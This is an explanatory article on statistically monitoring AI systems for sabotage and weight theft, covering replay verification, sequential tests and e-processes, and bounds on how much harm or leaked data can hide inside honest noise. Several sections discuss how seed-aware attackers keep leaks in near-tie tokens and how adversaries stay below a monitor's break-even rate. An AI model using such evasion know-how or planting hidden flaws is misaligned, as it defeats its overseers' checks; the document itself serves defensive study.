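An engineer can use physics to predict the water level, but no equation predicts the next line an honest coding agent will write. The monitor's designer has to find something else to compare the agent's code against, and that choice determines what a residual means.

| Reference | Residual | What it can reveal | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
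| Replay on a trusted copy | Output that differs from the copy's | A tampered, faulty or substituted system | Harm that the copy would produce too |
| Another model on matched tasks | Differences in flaw rate or habits | Tendencies that the other model lacks | Shared faults, and most single acts |
| Tests of the output | Failed tests | Harm that the tests cover, whatever its cause | Harm that no test covers |
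| A reviewer's score | A score outside the range for honest work | Problems that nobody specified beforehand | Flaws that the reviewer cannot recognize |

A replay reruns the same input on a trusted copy of the system and checks whether the output matches. It gives the most precise forecast, but the monitor needs the model itself, the software that runs it and a record of its random choices. Customers of a commercial service usually have none of these. *One Token Is Enough*, a 2026 paper on fingerprinting language models, describes how a client who sees only text can compare a provider's answers with those of a deployment the client trusts, such as the developer's own service. This can expose a provider that has quietly substituted a cheaper model. But the method compares only how often different answers occur, so it can't show whether a particular answer was the right one.

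Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measured how much worse a monitor performs without the record of random choices. Their fallback score, cross-entropy, is based on how improbable each token is under a trusted model. It needed roughly five to ten times as many samples as the replay score to detect some faults. In their tests, a simple adjustment to the server also reduced detection by cross-entropy to near chance, while the replay score still worked.

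Comparison with a different model is weaker still, because the residual also reflects differences in ability. The problem is worse in open-ended work, where two programmers can write correct solutions to the same task with hardly a line in common, so a large difference between an agent's code and a reference solution is normal. Honest attempts to fix the same bug also often differ in whether they succeed, so a failure where a reference run succeeded would be weak evidence of subversion. Over thousands of matched tasks, such a comparison can show that an agent has an unusual habit, but it can rarely show that a particular act was wrong.

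Tests of the output predict only that the work will meet a stated requirement. They measure harm directly, so they catch both accidental and deliberate flaws, but they can miss flaws outside that requirement. For example, a test that checks whether a payment program adds up its totals will not detect that the program also saves customers' card numbers in an open file.

A reviewer, either a person or another model, can notice the card numbers without being told to look for them. The reviewer gives each piece of work a suspicion score. These scores don't follow a known distribution such as chi-squared, so the designers set the alarm threshold from scores on honest work. With 2,000 honest tasks and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, for example, they would set it so that the 20 highest scores raise an alarm. This controls false alarms but doesn't make the reviewer better at spotting sabotage.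 If sabotaged work gets the same scores as honest work, as nearly happened with the human auditors in the study by Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, no threshold will separate the two.

### Replaying a language model with the same seed

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to giving a language model the kind of forecast that a physical system has. Its goal was to detect theft of a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The servers that answer users' requests hold these weights, so an attacker who controlled one could hide pieces of them in ordinary-looking responses (steganography). The company can restrict most other routes out of its data center, but the server has to send responses to users.

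The defense relies on how the server chooses tokens. The random numbers it uses come from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. In a common method, called Gumbel-max sampling, the software adds one random number to the model's score for each candidate token and picks the highest sum. A verifier that knows the seed can recreate the random numbers, and so can predict the token itself and not just its probability. Here is an invented example with three candidates, at a temperature of 1:

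| Candidate | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| river | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| stream | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| lake | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

An honest server should return "stream", even though the model rates "river" higher. If the server returned "river" instead, the residual would be 0.3, the gap between the two sums. If it returned "lake", the residual would be 2.0.

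Rounding differences between computers can make an honest server return the wrong token, so the verifier has to estimate the probability that an honest server with this seed would have returned this token, given normal numerical noise. Rinberg and colleagues call this probability the fixed-seed sampling likelihood. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.14. A gap of 0.3 is then about 2.1 standard deviations, and an honest server would return "river" about 1.7% of the time. A gap of 2.0 is 14 standard deviations, so an honest server would practically never return "lake". Dividing the gap by the noise's standard deviation is the same normalizing step as in the water tank.

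The verifier feeds the logged prompt and response through the trusted copy together and gets its prediction for each position, given the text actually sent up to that point. If the verifier generated a new response instead, the two texts would diverge after one mismatch. Checking takes only one pass, so it is typically three to ten times faster than generating. Over 98% of tokens match exactly, according to Karvonen and colleagues, who developed the scoring method at the same time as the theft study and include several of its authors.

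### How wide to make the honest range

In DiFR ("divergence from reference"), Karvonen and colleagues used the gap itself as a score, cutting off extreme values and averaging over many tokens. They set the threshold using honest runs, then tested whether the score could detect servers with a wrong setting. They collected about a million tokens from each of nine configurations of three models. The honest configurations differed in hardware or software. The faulty ones used a wrong seed, a slightly raised temperature, or numbers stored with less precision.

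The score separated runs with the most crudely compressed weights from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because a server with a small fault still produces the correct token more than 95% of the time.

The results depended on which runs counted as honest. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, pooling honest runs from two types of processor widened the normal range so much that the average score no longer reliably detected a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server, it detected the change within a few thousand tokens. Another program for running the same model differed from the reference about as much as one of the deliberate faults did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest pool, and they note that users have to decide whether such differences are acceptable.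 The normal range is therefore partly the designer's choice, and each variation the designer accepts as normal makes real faults of the same size harder to detect.

Detection also depends on how the verifier summarizes the scores. In one test, a simulated bug made the server choose at random between the model's top two candidates for 1% of tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score did not detect this bug, but summaries that gave more weight to rare, large gaps did. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several summaries side by side, although each one adds its own false alarms.

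### How much a tampered server could leak

Rinberg and colleagues described the theft as a game and asked how well any attacker could do, however it hid the weights. A referee draws a random string of n bits, which stands in for the weights, and a random seed. The attacker's program on the server sees both and writes a response. The monitor, called the "warden", examines the response, and the attacker loses if the warden flags it. Otherwise, an accomplice outside reads the response and tries to reconstruct the string. The attacker wins only if the accomplice gets every bit right.

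A warden is (α, ε)-secure if it flags honest responses with probability at most α and no attacker wins with probability greater than 2⁻ⁿ + ε, where 2⁻ⁿ is the chance of winning by a blind guess. This limits both false alarms and misses.

The bound on leaked information comes from counting. If the warden would accept A different tokens at some position, the attacker's choice among them can carry at most log₂ A bits. The limit for a whole response is the sum over its positions:

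maximum leak = Σ log₂ A(t)

A position carries no information if only one token is acceptable there, one bit if two are, and three bits if eight are. Without any check, a token could carry about 16 bits. In a simplified version of the theory, 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, so a 500-token response could leak about 10 bits, compared with 8,000 without a check. This bound holds whatever code the attacker uses, even if the accomplice knows the seed.

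To measure the limit on real models, the team used four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters to generate responses of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest model, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible likelihood score, so no threshold on that score alone could bring false alarms below 0.1%. The team therefore added a second check, which labels a token that fails the likelihood test "suspicious" if it is among the model's top-ranked candidates (the top eight in the main results) and "dangerous" if it is not.

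With both checks, an attacker could leak less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum from Qwen3-30B-A3B without detection, which slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. The minimum time to steal a one-terabyte model from servers that send out about a terabyte a day rises from about one day to more than 200. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that a determined attacker can double the leak, which would reduce the slowdown to about 100 times. Either slowdown helps protect something as large as a model, which may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it, but would do little to protect something as small as a password.

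The abstract gives the false-alarm rate for this result as below 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions gives it as 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The plots in the appendix measure false alarms in percent, so 0.01% is almost certainly correct and the abstract is missing a percent sign. If false alarms were independent across tokens, a rate of 1% per token would produce at least one in 99% of honest 500-token responses, while a rate of 0.01% would produce at least one in about 5%. The 0.01% rate counts only "dangerous" tokens and leaves out "suspicious" ones, which may be up to 0.5% of tokens.

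A false-alarm rate of 5% per response is still too high for a system that runs all day and raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that such a rule flagged nearly every honest server within 250 responses. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately did not specify how to combine tokens into an alarm, because the best rule depends on how an attacker spreads out the leak.

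Their guarantee also assumes that the verification server is honest, that the logs are complete, and that the attacker can't choose the seeds or send data by another route, such as the timing of responses. The company can check only a sample of responses, as long as the attacker can't predict which ones it will check. If 1% of responses carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

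A mismatch does not prove theft, because the same check also detects software faults. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's servers that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Investigators would still have to determine whether theft or a fault caused the mismatch.

More importantly for AI sabotage, the replay catches a tampered server but not a model whose intended output is harmful. Rinberg and colleagues state in a footnote that their scheme offers no defense if the model itself is meant to reveal the weights. Likewise, if a coding agent's own weights lead it to plant a bug, the trusted copy has the same weights and will predict the same bug token for token, so the residual will be zero.

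### When almost every alarm is false

For harm that the model itself causes, the monitor has to rely on the weaker references, which have much higher error rates. Even when those rates look good in a test, nearly all the alarms in actual use can be false, because sabotage may be very rare.

Suppose an agent takes a million actions and ten of them are sabotage. The monitor detects 90% of sabotaged actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones:

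| | Sabotaged actions | Honest actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |
| Alarms | 9 | about 10,000 |
| No alarm | 1 | about 990,000 |

Only nine of roughly 10,009 alarms are real, or about one in 1,100. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. An alarm is 90 times as probable for a sabotaged action as for an honest one, which is strong evidence by most standards, but the odds of sabotage before the alarm were only 1 to 99,999. Multiplying those odds by 90 raises them to about 1 to 1,100.

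Better detection can't fix this, because a monitor that caught all ten sabotaged actions would add only one true alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%, or nine in a million. To be 95% confident that they had reached that rate, designers would need to see about 333,000 honest actions in a row without a false alarm, and those actions would have to resemble the agent's real work.

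Adding a different kind of check is usually easier. Suppose a second monitor with the same error rates examines only the flagged actions, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. About eight true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so one alarm in 13 would be real. Independence is a generous assumption, because honest code that looks strange to one reviewer will often look strange to another. A test of the output is therefore probably a better check on a reviewer's score than a second reviewer.

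An alarm that is wrong 1,100 times for each time it is right may still be worth having. The monitor has narrowed a million actions to about 10,000 while keeping nine of the ten sabotaged ones, whereas a random sample of that size would probably contain none of them. If each review cost $10, the operator would spend about $100,000, or $11,000 for each sabotaged action among the alarms. That is worth paying if one act of sabotage could destroy a company's records, but not if it would only slow down a web page. The calculation assumes that reviewers can still recognize sabotage after thousands of false alarms.

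## Adding up weak evidence over many actions

In the coding-agent example, one serious flaw multiplies the odds of subversion by only 1.5, and one clean task multiplies them by 0.99. Over thousands of independent tasks, these small factors can multiply into strong evidence. Adding their logarithms is easier, so each flaw adds 0.405 to a running total and each clean task subtracts 0.0103. An operator will want to check the total often, because waiting gives a saboteur more time. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable for repeated checks because their false-alarm rates hold for only one check.

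### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

In a fixed-sample test, the designer decides in advance how many tasks to examine, then computes a p-value, the probability that an honest agent would produce a result at least as extreme. Raising an alarm when the p-value is below 5% gives a false-alarm rate of 5% if the operator checks once. An operator who checks after every batch, and stops at the first p-value below 5%, gives an honest agent many chances to look guilty. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* lists the rates that result from evenly spaced checks on normally distributed data:

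| Number of checks at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five independent tests would give 23%. The rate grows more slowly here because each check reuses the earlier data, but it keeps growing. Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* that someone who keeps collecting data and checking will typically reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

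People check results while still collecting data for sensible reasons. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) quote a researcher who was lead author on a well-known psychology study of "power posing" and later disavowed its conclusion. Her team ran about 25 subjects, then 10 more, then 7, then 5, and checked the effect along the way. At the time, this "seemed like saving money".

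Anytime-valid tests, which are designed for repeated checking, avoid the problem. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys with no real effect and checked each one after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Conventional p-values produced far too many false positives, while an anytime-valid test kept the false positive rate below 5%.

### Wald's sequential test

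The statistician Abraham Wald developed the first such method in the 1940s. His sequential probability ratio test works as follows:

1. Choose an honest flaw rate, a subverted flaw rate, a tolerable false-alarm rate α and a tolerable miss rate β.
2. Start the total at 0.
3. After each task, add the logarithm of its likelihood ratio.
4. Raise an alarm if the total reaches ln(1/α). Clear the agent if it falls to ln β. Otherwise, continue.

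For α = 1% and β = 5%, the alarm line is at 4.6 and the clearing line is at −3.0. If an honest agent's flaw rate is 2% and a subverted agent's is 3%, the test needs on average roughly 2,000 tasks to reach a verdict on the subverted agent and 1,500 on the honest one. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates always needs about 3,700 tasks.

Ramdas and Wang found a similar saving for the 60% coin. With both error rates at 5%, the best fixed test takes 280 tosses, while Wald's test took an average of about 138 for a fair coin and 139 for a biased one. Wald proved that when each hypothesis fully specifies the probability of every outcome, no test with error rates as low or lower needs fewer observations on average.

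The test performs much worse when the designer has chosen the wrong alternative hypothesis. For a coin that landed heads 55% of the time, Wald's test took 235 tosses on average and detected the bias only about half the time. The coding monitor has the same weakness. The evidence from one flaw offsets the evidence from about 40 clean tasks, so the total tends to rise only if the flaw rate is above roughly 2.47%. An agent with a flaw rate of 2.4% produces a fifth more flaws than an honest one, but the test will usually classify it as honest.

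### How many tasks the 2% example needs

The average evidence per task from a subverted agent is the KL divergence. If a subverted agent's flaw rate is 3% and an honest agent's is 2%, this is about 0.0022 nats (natural-log units). Evidence of 100 to 1 is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, so reaching it takes about 4.6/0.0022 ≈ 2,100 tasks on average. Individual runs vary widely, and after 2,100 tasks there is still about an 8% chance that the evidence from a subverted agent favors honesty. If an operator initially put the probability of subversion at 1%, 100-to-1 evidence would raise it only to about 50%.

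If the subverted agent's flaw rate is 2.1%, the evidence falls to 0.000025 nats per task, and the same strength of evidence takes about 183,000 tasks. A tenth of the excess therefore requires almost 90 times the work. To see why, write p for the honest flaw rate and d for the excess. The divergence is

D = (p + d) · ln(1 + d/p) + (1 − p − d) · ln(1 − d/(1 − p))

For small x, ln(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2. If we substitute this and drop the terms in d³, the first half becomes d + d²/(2p) and the second becomes −d + d²/(2(1 − p)). The two d's cancel, which leaves

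D ≈ d²/(2p) + d²/(2(1 − p)) = d² / (2p(1 − p))

Evidence per task is therefore the squared excess divided by 2p(1 − p), and halving the excess roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. The approximation is good when the excess is small compared with the honest rate and too high when it isn't:

| Subverted flaw rate | Evidence per task (nats) | Approximation | Average number of tasks for 100-to-1 evidence |
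| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1% | 0.0000251 | 0.0000255 | 183,000 |
| 2.5% | 0.00059 | 0.00064 | 7,800 |
| 3% | 0.0022 | 0.0026 | 2,100 |
| 5% | 0.016 | 0.023 | 280 |

The same one-point excess is much harder to detect when the honest error rate is near 50% than when it is 2%. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculated that ruling out a one-point rise in a simulated robot task with a reference rate of 45% would take an average of at least 22,942 trials. The experiment allowed only 40.

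The inverse-square relation also appears in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026), which tests whether players in a repeated game could have gained by playing differently. Apart from a logarithmic factor, its bound on the average detection time grows with one over the square of the possible gain. The test needs a minimum gain above zero, because no test can reliably detect deviations that may be arbitrarily small.

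### When the agent changes partway through

Wald's test assumes that the agent is either honest throughout or subverted from the first task. Suppose an agent works honestly for 5,000 tasks and then starts planting flaws, and the operator keeps a running total without ever clearing the agent. The total falls to about −9.7 during the honest period. After the agent starts planting flaws, the total takes about 4,400 tasks to return to zero and another 2,100 to reach 100-to-1 evidence of subversion.

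CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", fixes this by never letting the score fall below zero:

1. Start the score at 0.
2. After each task, add the logarithm of its likelihood ratio.
3. If the score is now negative, reset it to 0.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

A run of clean tasks leaves the score at 0. The first flaw raises it to 0.41, another 20 clean tasks lower it to 0.20, and a second flaw raises it to 0.61. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of such methods, explains that this works because the average log-likelihood ratio is negative before the change and positive after it, with a size equal to a KL divergence in each case.

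An honest agent will take at least e^h tasks on average to cause a false alarm, according to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019). *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the approximate detection delay for high thresholds, which works out to h divided by the KL divergence. To average at least 100,000 tasks between false alarms, an operator could set the threshold h to 11.5, and detecting the 3% agent would then take about 5,200 tasks. The e^h bound is very cautious when each task carries so little evidence, so simulating honest work would probably justify a lower threshold and a shorter delay.

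*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) notes that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average detection delay among all rules with the same average time between false alarms. This result assumes that the designer knows both flaw rates. However, CUSUM limits only how often false alarms occur, so it will eventually flag an honest agent if the operator watches for long enough.

### Betting against an honest agent

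An e-process is a running score of evidence that controls the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. Ramdas and colleagues describe it as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with $1 and bets, task after task, that the agent is not honest. If the odds are fair for an honest agent, the gambler can't expect to profit from one, so a large fortune is evidence against honesty. For a flaw rate, the procedure is:

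1. Start with wealth M = 1.
2. Before each task, choose a bet size λ between 0 and 1/p, using only earlier results.
3. After the task, multiply M by 1 + λ(X − p), where X is 1 for a serious flaw and 0 otherwise.
4. Raise an alarm when M reaches 1/α.

If the honest flaw rate is at most p, the average multiplier is at most 1, whatever the bet. The average wealth therefore can't exceed $1 at any stopping point the gambler might choose, which is the defining property of an e-process. Ville's inequality follows:

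P(M ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $100. If this happened with more than 1% of honest agents, the gambler's average wealth would exceed $1, which is impossible. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever flagging an honest agent, even if the operator checks after every task for years.

With λ = 0.51 in the 2% example, a flaw multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a clean task multiplies it by 0.99. These are the same likelihood ratios as before, and when the alternative is known, no other bet makes the logarithm of wealth grow faster on average. According to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), the growth rate per observation approaches the KL divergence, so an e-process needs about as many tasks as the table above suggests. Its bets can change as results arrive, but the gambler should avoid staking everything, because wealth can't recover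 from zero.

A gambler who doesn't know which alternative to bet on can split the dollar among several and add up the winnings. For the saboteur that puts all of its extra flaws in oversight code, where an honest agent errs in only 0.1% of tasks, betting on flaws there would produce 100-to-1 evidence in about 280 tasks instead of 2,100. If the operator had ten equally clean places to watch and put 10 cents on each, the winning bet would have to grow 1,000-fold to reach the same total. That would take about 420 tasks, only 140 more than if the operator had known where to look.

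Operators can also extend an inconclusive investigation. Ramdas and Wang explain that operators can multiply the evidence from a first batch by the evidence from a second, even if they collected the second only because the first looked promising. They must count every batch they run, including those that favor the agent.

The honest flaw rate is uncertain, so a careful monitor compares an agent's rate with the top of the honest rate's confidence interval. For 200 flaws in 10,000 honest tasks, the top is about 2.3%. The evidence from an agent with a 3% flaw rate then falls to 0.0010 nats per task, and the average wait for 100-to-1 evidence rises from 2,100 tasks to about 4,600. An agent with a 2.1% rate would be caught only by luck, since 2.1% could be the honest rate. Measuring the honest rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 300,000 honest tasks, more than the 183,000 tasks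 needed to detect the 2.1% agent if the honest rate were known exactly.

### Adding up mismatches from a replayed model

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied an e-process to the replay check for servers that leak data through their choice of tokens. Rounding causes mismatches on honest servers too, mostly when the two leading candidate tokens are nearly tied. The team therefore also recorded the margin between those two candidates in the trusted replay. Rounding is a less plausible explanation for a mismatch when the margin is wide.

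Their monitor treats a whole response as one observation, which avoids any assumption that tokens within it are independent:

1. Use 125 honest responses to set seven margin thresholds, from zero to a little over 2. Each threshold defines an event: the response contains at least one mismatch with a margin that wide or wider.
2. Use another 125 honest responses to count how often each event occurs, and compute a Clopper-Pearson upper bound q for its honest rate.
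3. After each new response, multiply the evidence for each event by 1 + λ(A − q), where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. The bet λ depends only on earlier responses. It is zero unless the event's estimated rate exceeds q, and a cap ensures that no response can cut the evidence by more than half.
4. Average the seven scores and raise an alarm at 200.

Suppose calibration puts an event's honest rate at no more than 10%, and the event has occurred in about 20% of recent responses. Another occurrence would double the evidence, and a response without the event would reduce it by 11%. An alarm that goes off when the evidence reaches 200 has a false-alarm probability of at most 0.5%. Allowing another 0.5% for the chance that calibration underestimated an honest rate raises the limit on the overall false-alarm probability to 1%.

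The team tested four models on prompts from real conversations. From 250 held-out responses per setting, they drew 1,000 streams of 250 responses each, with replacement. No honest stream raised an alarm. (The streams reuse the same 250 responses, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 separate deployments would give.)

Attackers came in two kinds. Those without the seed could not tell which token the trusted copy would expect, so some of their changes fell at wide margins. The monitor caught them in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. Attackers with the seed could keep to near-ties, at the cost of leaking less. The team tried three leak rates for them, all below 0.05 bits per token:

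| Model | Without the seed: median responses before the alarm | With the seed: streams caught within 250 responses, from lowest to highest leak rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

At the highest rate tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B, 250 responses could carry about 2,100 bits undetected, enough for several passwords.

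### Why one model's noise gives more cover than another's

The same attack is easier to hide on some models because their honest replays are noisier. These are the mismatches in 250 honest responses from each model:

| Model | Tokens that mismatch | Responses with a mismatch | Mismatches per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |
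| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |

The share of responses with a mismatch is a poor guide to how well an attacker can hide. Qwen3-32B has a higher share than Qwen3-30B-A3B, partly because its responses are longer, yet the monitor caught the attackers who had the seed on Qwen3-32B and missed them on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The margin at which mismatches occur matters more. Across the models, 10% to 40% of tokens mismatch at the tightest ties, but fewer than 0.1% do at the widest margins. OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B have more honest mismatches at wide margins than the other two models, so their calibrated bounds are higher and an attacker's extra mismatches barely exceed them.

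Both of the noisier models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference might change which subnetworks a token passes through and so grow into a larger one. The team offers this only as a hypothesis, because the four models also differ in family and software.

The small calibration set also makes some attacks harder to detect. Even if none of the 125 responses triggered an event, the upper bound on its honest rate would be 5.6%, so a tampered server could trigger that event in one response in 20 without building up evidence. With 1,250 calibration responses, the bound would fall to about 0.6%. More calibration would not help with events whose honest rate really is high.

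The earlier hard alarm, which flags a server at its first "dangerous" token, did much worse in the same experiment. It flagged 98% to 100% of honest streams, because honest sampling sometimes picks a lower-ranked token, which rounding can then turn into a dangerous mismatch. It flagged no streams from attackers without the seed, because these attackers always chose highly ranked tokens, which never count as dangerous.

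### Following an agent through a job

Agents' jobs rarely have an exact replay, but they often come with a reviewer's score for each step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) used such scores to predict, while an agent was still working, whether its final answer would be wrong. At each step, a simple classifier uses the scores so far to estimate the likelihood ratio between failing and succeeding jobs. The monitor raises an alarm if the ratio passes a threshold.

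Because the ratio is only an estimate, it may not be a true e-process, and Ville's threshold of 1/α may allow too many false alarms, as it did on two of the datasets in the main results. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from data. They recorded the highest ratio that each successful calibration job reached and chose a threshold that few of these maxima would exceed. This accounts for all the checks within a job, however long it runs.

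On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the method was allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%. It caught 78% of failing jobs and flagged 31% of successful ones. A fixed cutoff on the raw scores caught 84% of failing jobs but flagged 60% of successful ones. When the cutoff for raw scores was calibrated in the same way as the method's own, it flagged only 12% of successful jobs but caught only 36% of failing ones. Combining the scores over time therefore helped a lot, even without better scores.

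A false-alarm rate of 31% may be acceptable for abandoning unpromising jobs early, but a sabotage monitor needs a far lower one. With the study's settings, a 1% limit would require at least 765 successful calibration jobs. With fewer, the method would never raise an alarm. The limit applies to each job separately, so the total number of false alarms would still grow as more jobs were run. The classifier was trained on jobs labeled correct or incorrect. To detect sabotage, it would need realistic examples of it, which are hard to obtain.

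### Audits that follow their suspicions

After finding one odd result, a good auditor usually looks for more like it instead of waiting for a random stream of tasks. Searching this way would bias an ordinary estimate of the error rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) showed how to draw valid conclusions from this kind of search.

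The null hypothesis is that the system meets a minimum standard on every group that makes up at least 5% of inputs. At each step, the auditor picks a group, draws a case from it and bets that the system will fall short. If the null hypothesis is true, no choice of groups can make the bets profitable on average, so Ville's inequality still applies. Since an auditor may need time to find a weakness, some versions also split the initial stake among possible starting dates, similar to CUSUM.

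In a test on science questions with a simulated weakness in chemistry, an auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it in as few as 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who had to find the weakness first needed more. The team also audited a language model that extracts social information from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the worst categories without being told what the categories were.

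Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues test a second null hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find a failure within a set budget of cases, and they prove that no valid test can usefully reject it before the auditor has spent that budget. When the auditor sampled by a fixed plan, systems with real weaknesses often passed. The small case counts are also too low for sabotage, because they come from groups with large drops in accuracy. An auditor looking for one extra flaw per hundred tasks would still need hundreds or thousands of cases, depending on how precisely they could guess where the flaws were.

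### When the guarantees fail

An e-process requires the honest flaw rate to stay at or below p, whatever has happened so far, but tasks need not be independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists reasons this may stop being true of a deployed model's flaw rate: users adapt to its answers, the documents it retrieves change, tools create feedback loops, and developers update the model.

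In the earlier example, a harder project raised the agent's honest flaw rate from 2% to 3%. An e-process built to detect a 3% rate will accumulate 100-to-1 evidence against this honest agent in about 2,100 tasks on average. Ville's inequality doesn't limit false alarms here because the agent no longer fits the null hypothesis. Using separate rates for easy and hard tasks again fixes the problem, as long as the monitor can tell which are which before seeing the result.

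Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues make a similar assumption. Their 1% bound holds only if the server was honest during calibration and the prompts, model, hardware and software have stayed the same since. The bound also applies to an average over prompts, so someone who deliberately sent prompts with many near-ties could set off false alarms on an honest server.

An adaptive adversary mainly causes monitors to miss subversion. Singh proves that if an adversary can behave exactly like an honest system until a finite test ends, no test can limit the harm it does afterward without also failing more of the honest systems.

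Monitoring therefore has to continue during the real work. If the monitor bets on one fixed alternative, an adversary that stays below the monitor's break-even rate, which was 2.47% in the coding example, can cause excess harm that grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Singh shows that spreading the bet over many possible rates limits the excess to roughly the square root of the number of tasks, even if the adversary can see the score.

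Singh also tried both monitors on simulated banking agents, against an attacker that knew the rule and saw the current score. Without a monitor, the agents committed an average of 12 security violations in 24 tasks. The fixed bet reduced this to 4.7 and the mixture to 3.8, and neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 runs without an attack. Part of the reduction came from the agents doing less work, because an alarm ended the run. Under the mixture monitor, they completed only about 12 tasks on average. The remaining violations would still be too many if even one were irreversible.

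## How much harm fits inside the noise

If a monitor watches an agent for a year without raising an alarm, the agent may be honest, or it may be doing harm too small for the monitor to detect. For machines under automatic control, Bai and colleagues derived how much harm could go unnoticed no matter which detector the defender uses.

### An attacker at the pump

Their setting fits the earlier water tank if we add a pump that a controller operates over a network. The gauge readings are not tampered with, but an attacker can replace the controller's commands to the pump. The attacker knows how the tank behaves, how noisy it is and what the controller's original commands were, but can't predict the noise. The controller has no information about the switch, so its Kalman filter bases its forecasts on commands that never reached the pump.

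Bai and colleagues measure harm by the long-run average squared error of these forecasts, divided by the residual's normal variance. In the healthy tank, the variance is 2 cm² for the forecast error and 4 cm² for the residual, so the normalized error is 0.5.

A strictly stealthy attacker, against whom no detector beats guessing, can't do damage in this setting. The residual combines the forecast error with the gauge noise, which has a variance of 2 cm² whatever the attacker does. If the residuals look exactly as they did before the attack, their variance is still 4 cm², which leaves 2 cm² for the forecast error, the same as in the healthy tank.

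An attacker who accepts some risk of detection can do damage. Bai and colleagues call an attack ε-stealthy if it limits how quickly any detector can become reliable. If a detector's miss rate always stays below some fixed level, its false-alarm probability can't fall faster in the long run than e^(−εk), where k is the number of readings. With ε = 0.01, this factor takes about 460 readings to reach 1%. An attack can be ε-stealthy only if the KL divergence grows by no more than ε nats per reading in the long run. For attacks whose statistics are stable over time, this condition is also sufficient.

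The next step is to find how large the residuals can become within that limit. Correlations between residuals add evidence without making the residuals larger, and so does any departure from the normal distribution. The largest residuals for a given amount of evidence are therefore independent and normal, with their variance multiplied by some factor α. For one output, the evidence per reading is then ½(α − 1 − ln α). Setting this equal to ε gives

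α = 1 + 2ε + ln α

For ε = 0.01, α is about 1.21. The variance of the residuals rises from 4 to 4.85 cm². The gauge noise still accounts for 2 cm² of this, so the variance of the forecast error rises from 2 to 2.85 cm². The normalized error rises by 0.21, from 0.5 to 0.71.

| Evidence limit ε (nats per reading) | Largest rise in normalized error | Typical forecast error (1.41 cm when healthy) | Average time to 100-to-1 evidence at one reading a minute |
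| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 1.44 cm | 32 days |
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 1.50 cm | 3 days |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.69 cm | 8 hours |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 2.26 cm | 46 minutes |
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.00 cm | 5 minutes |

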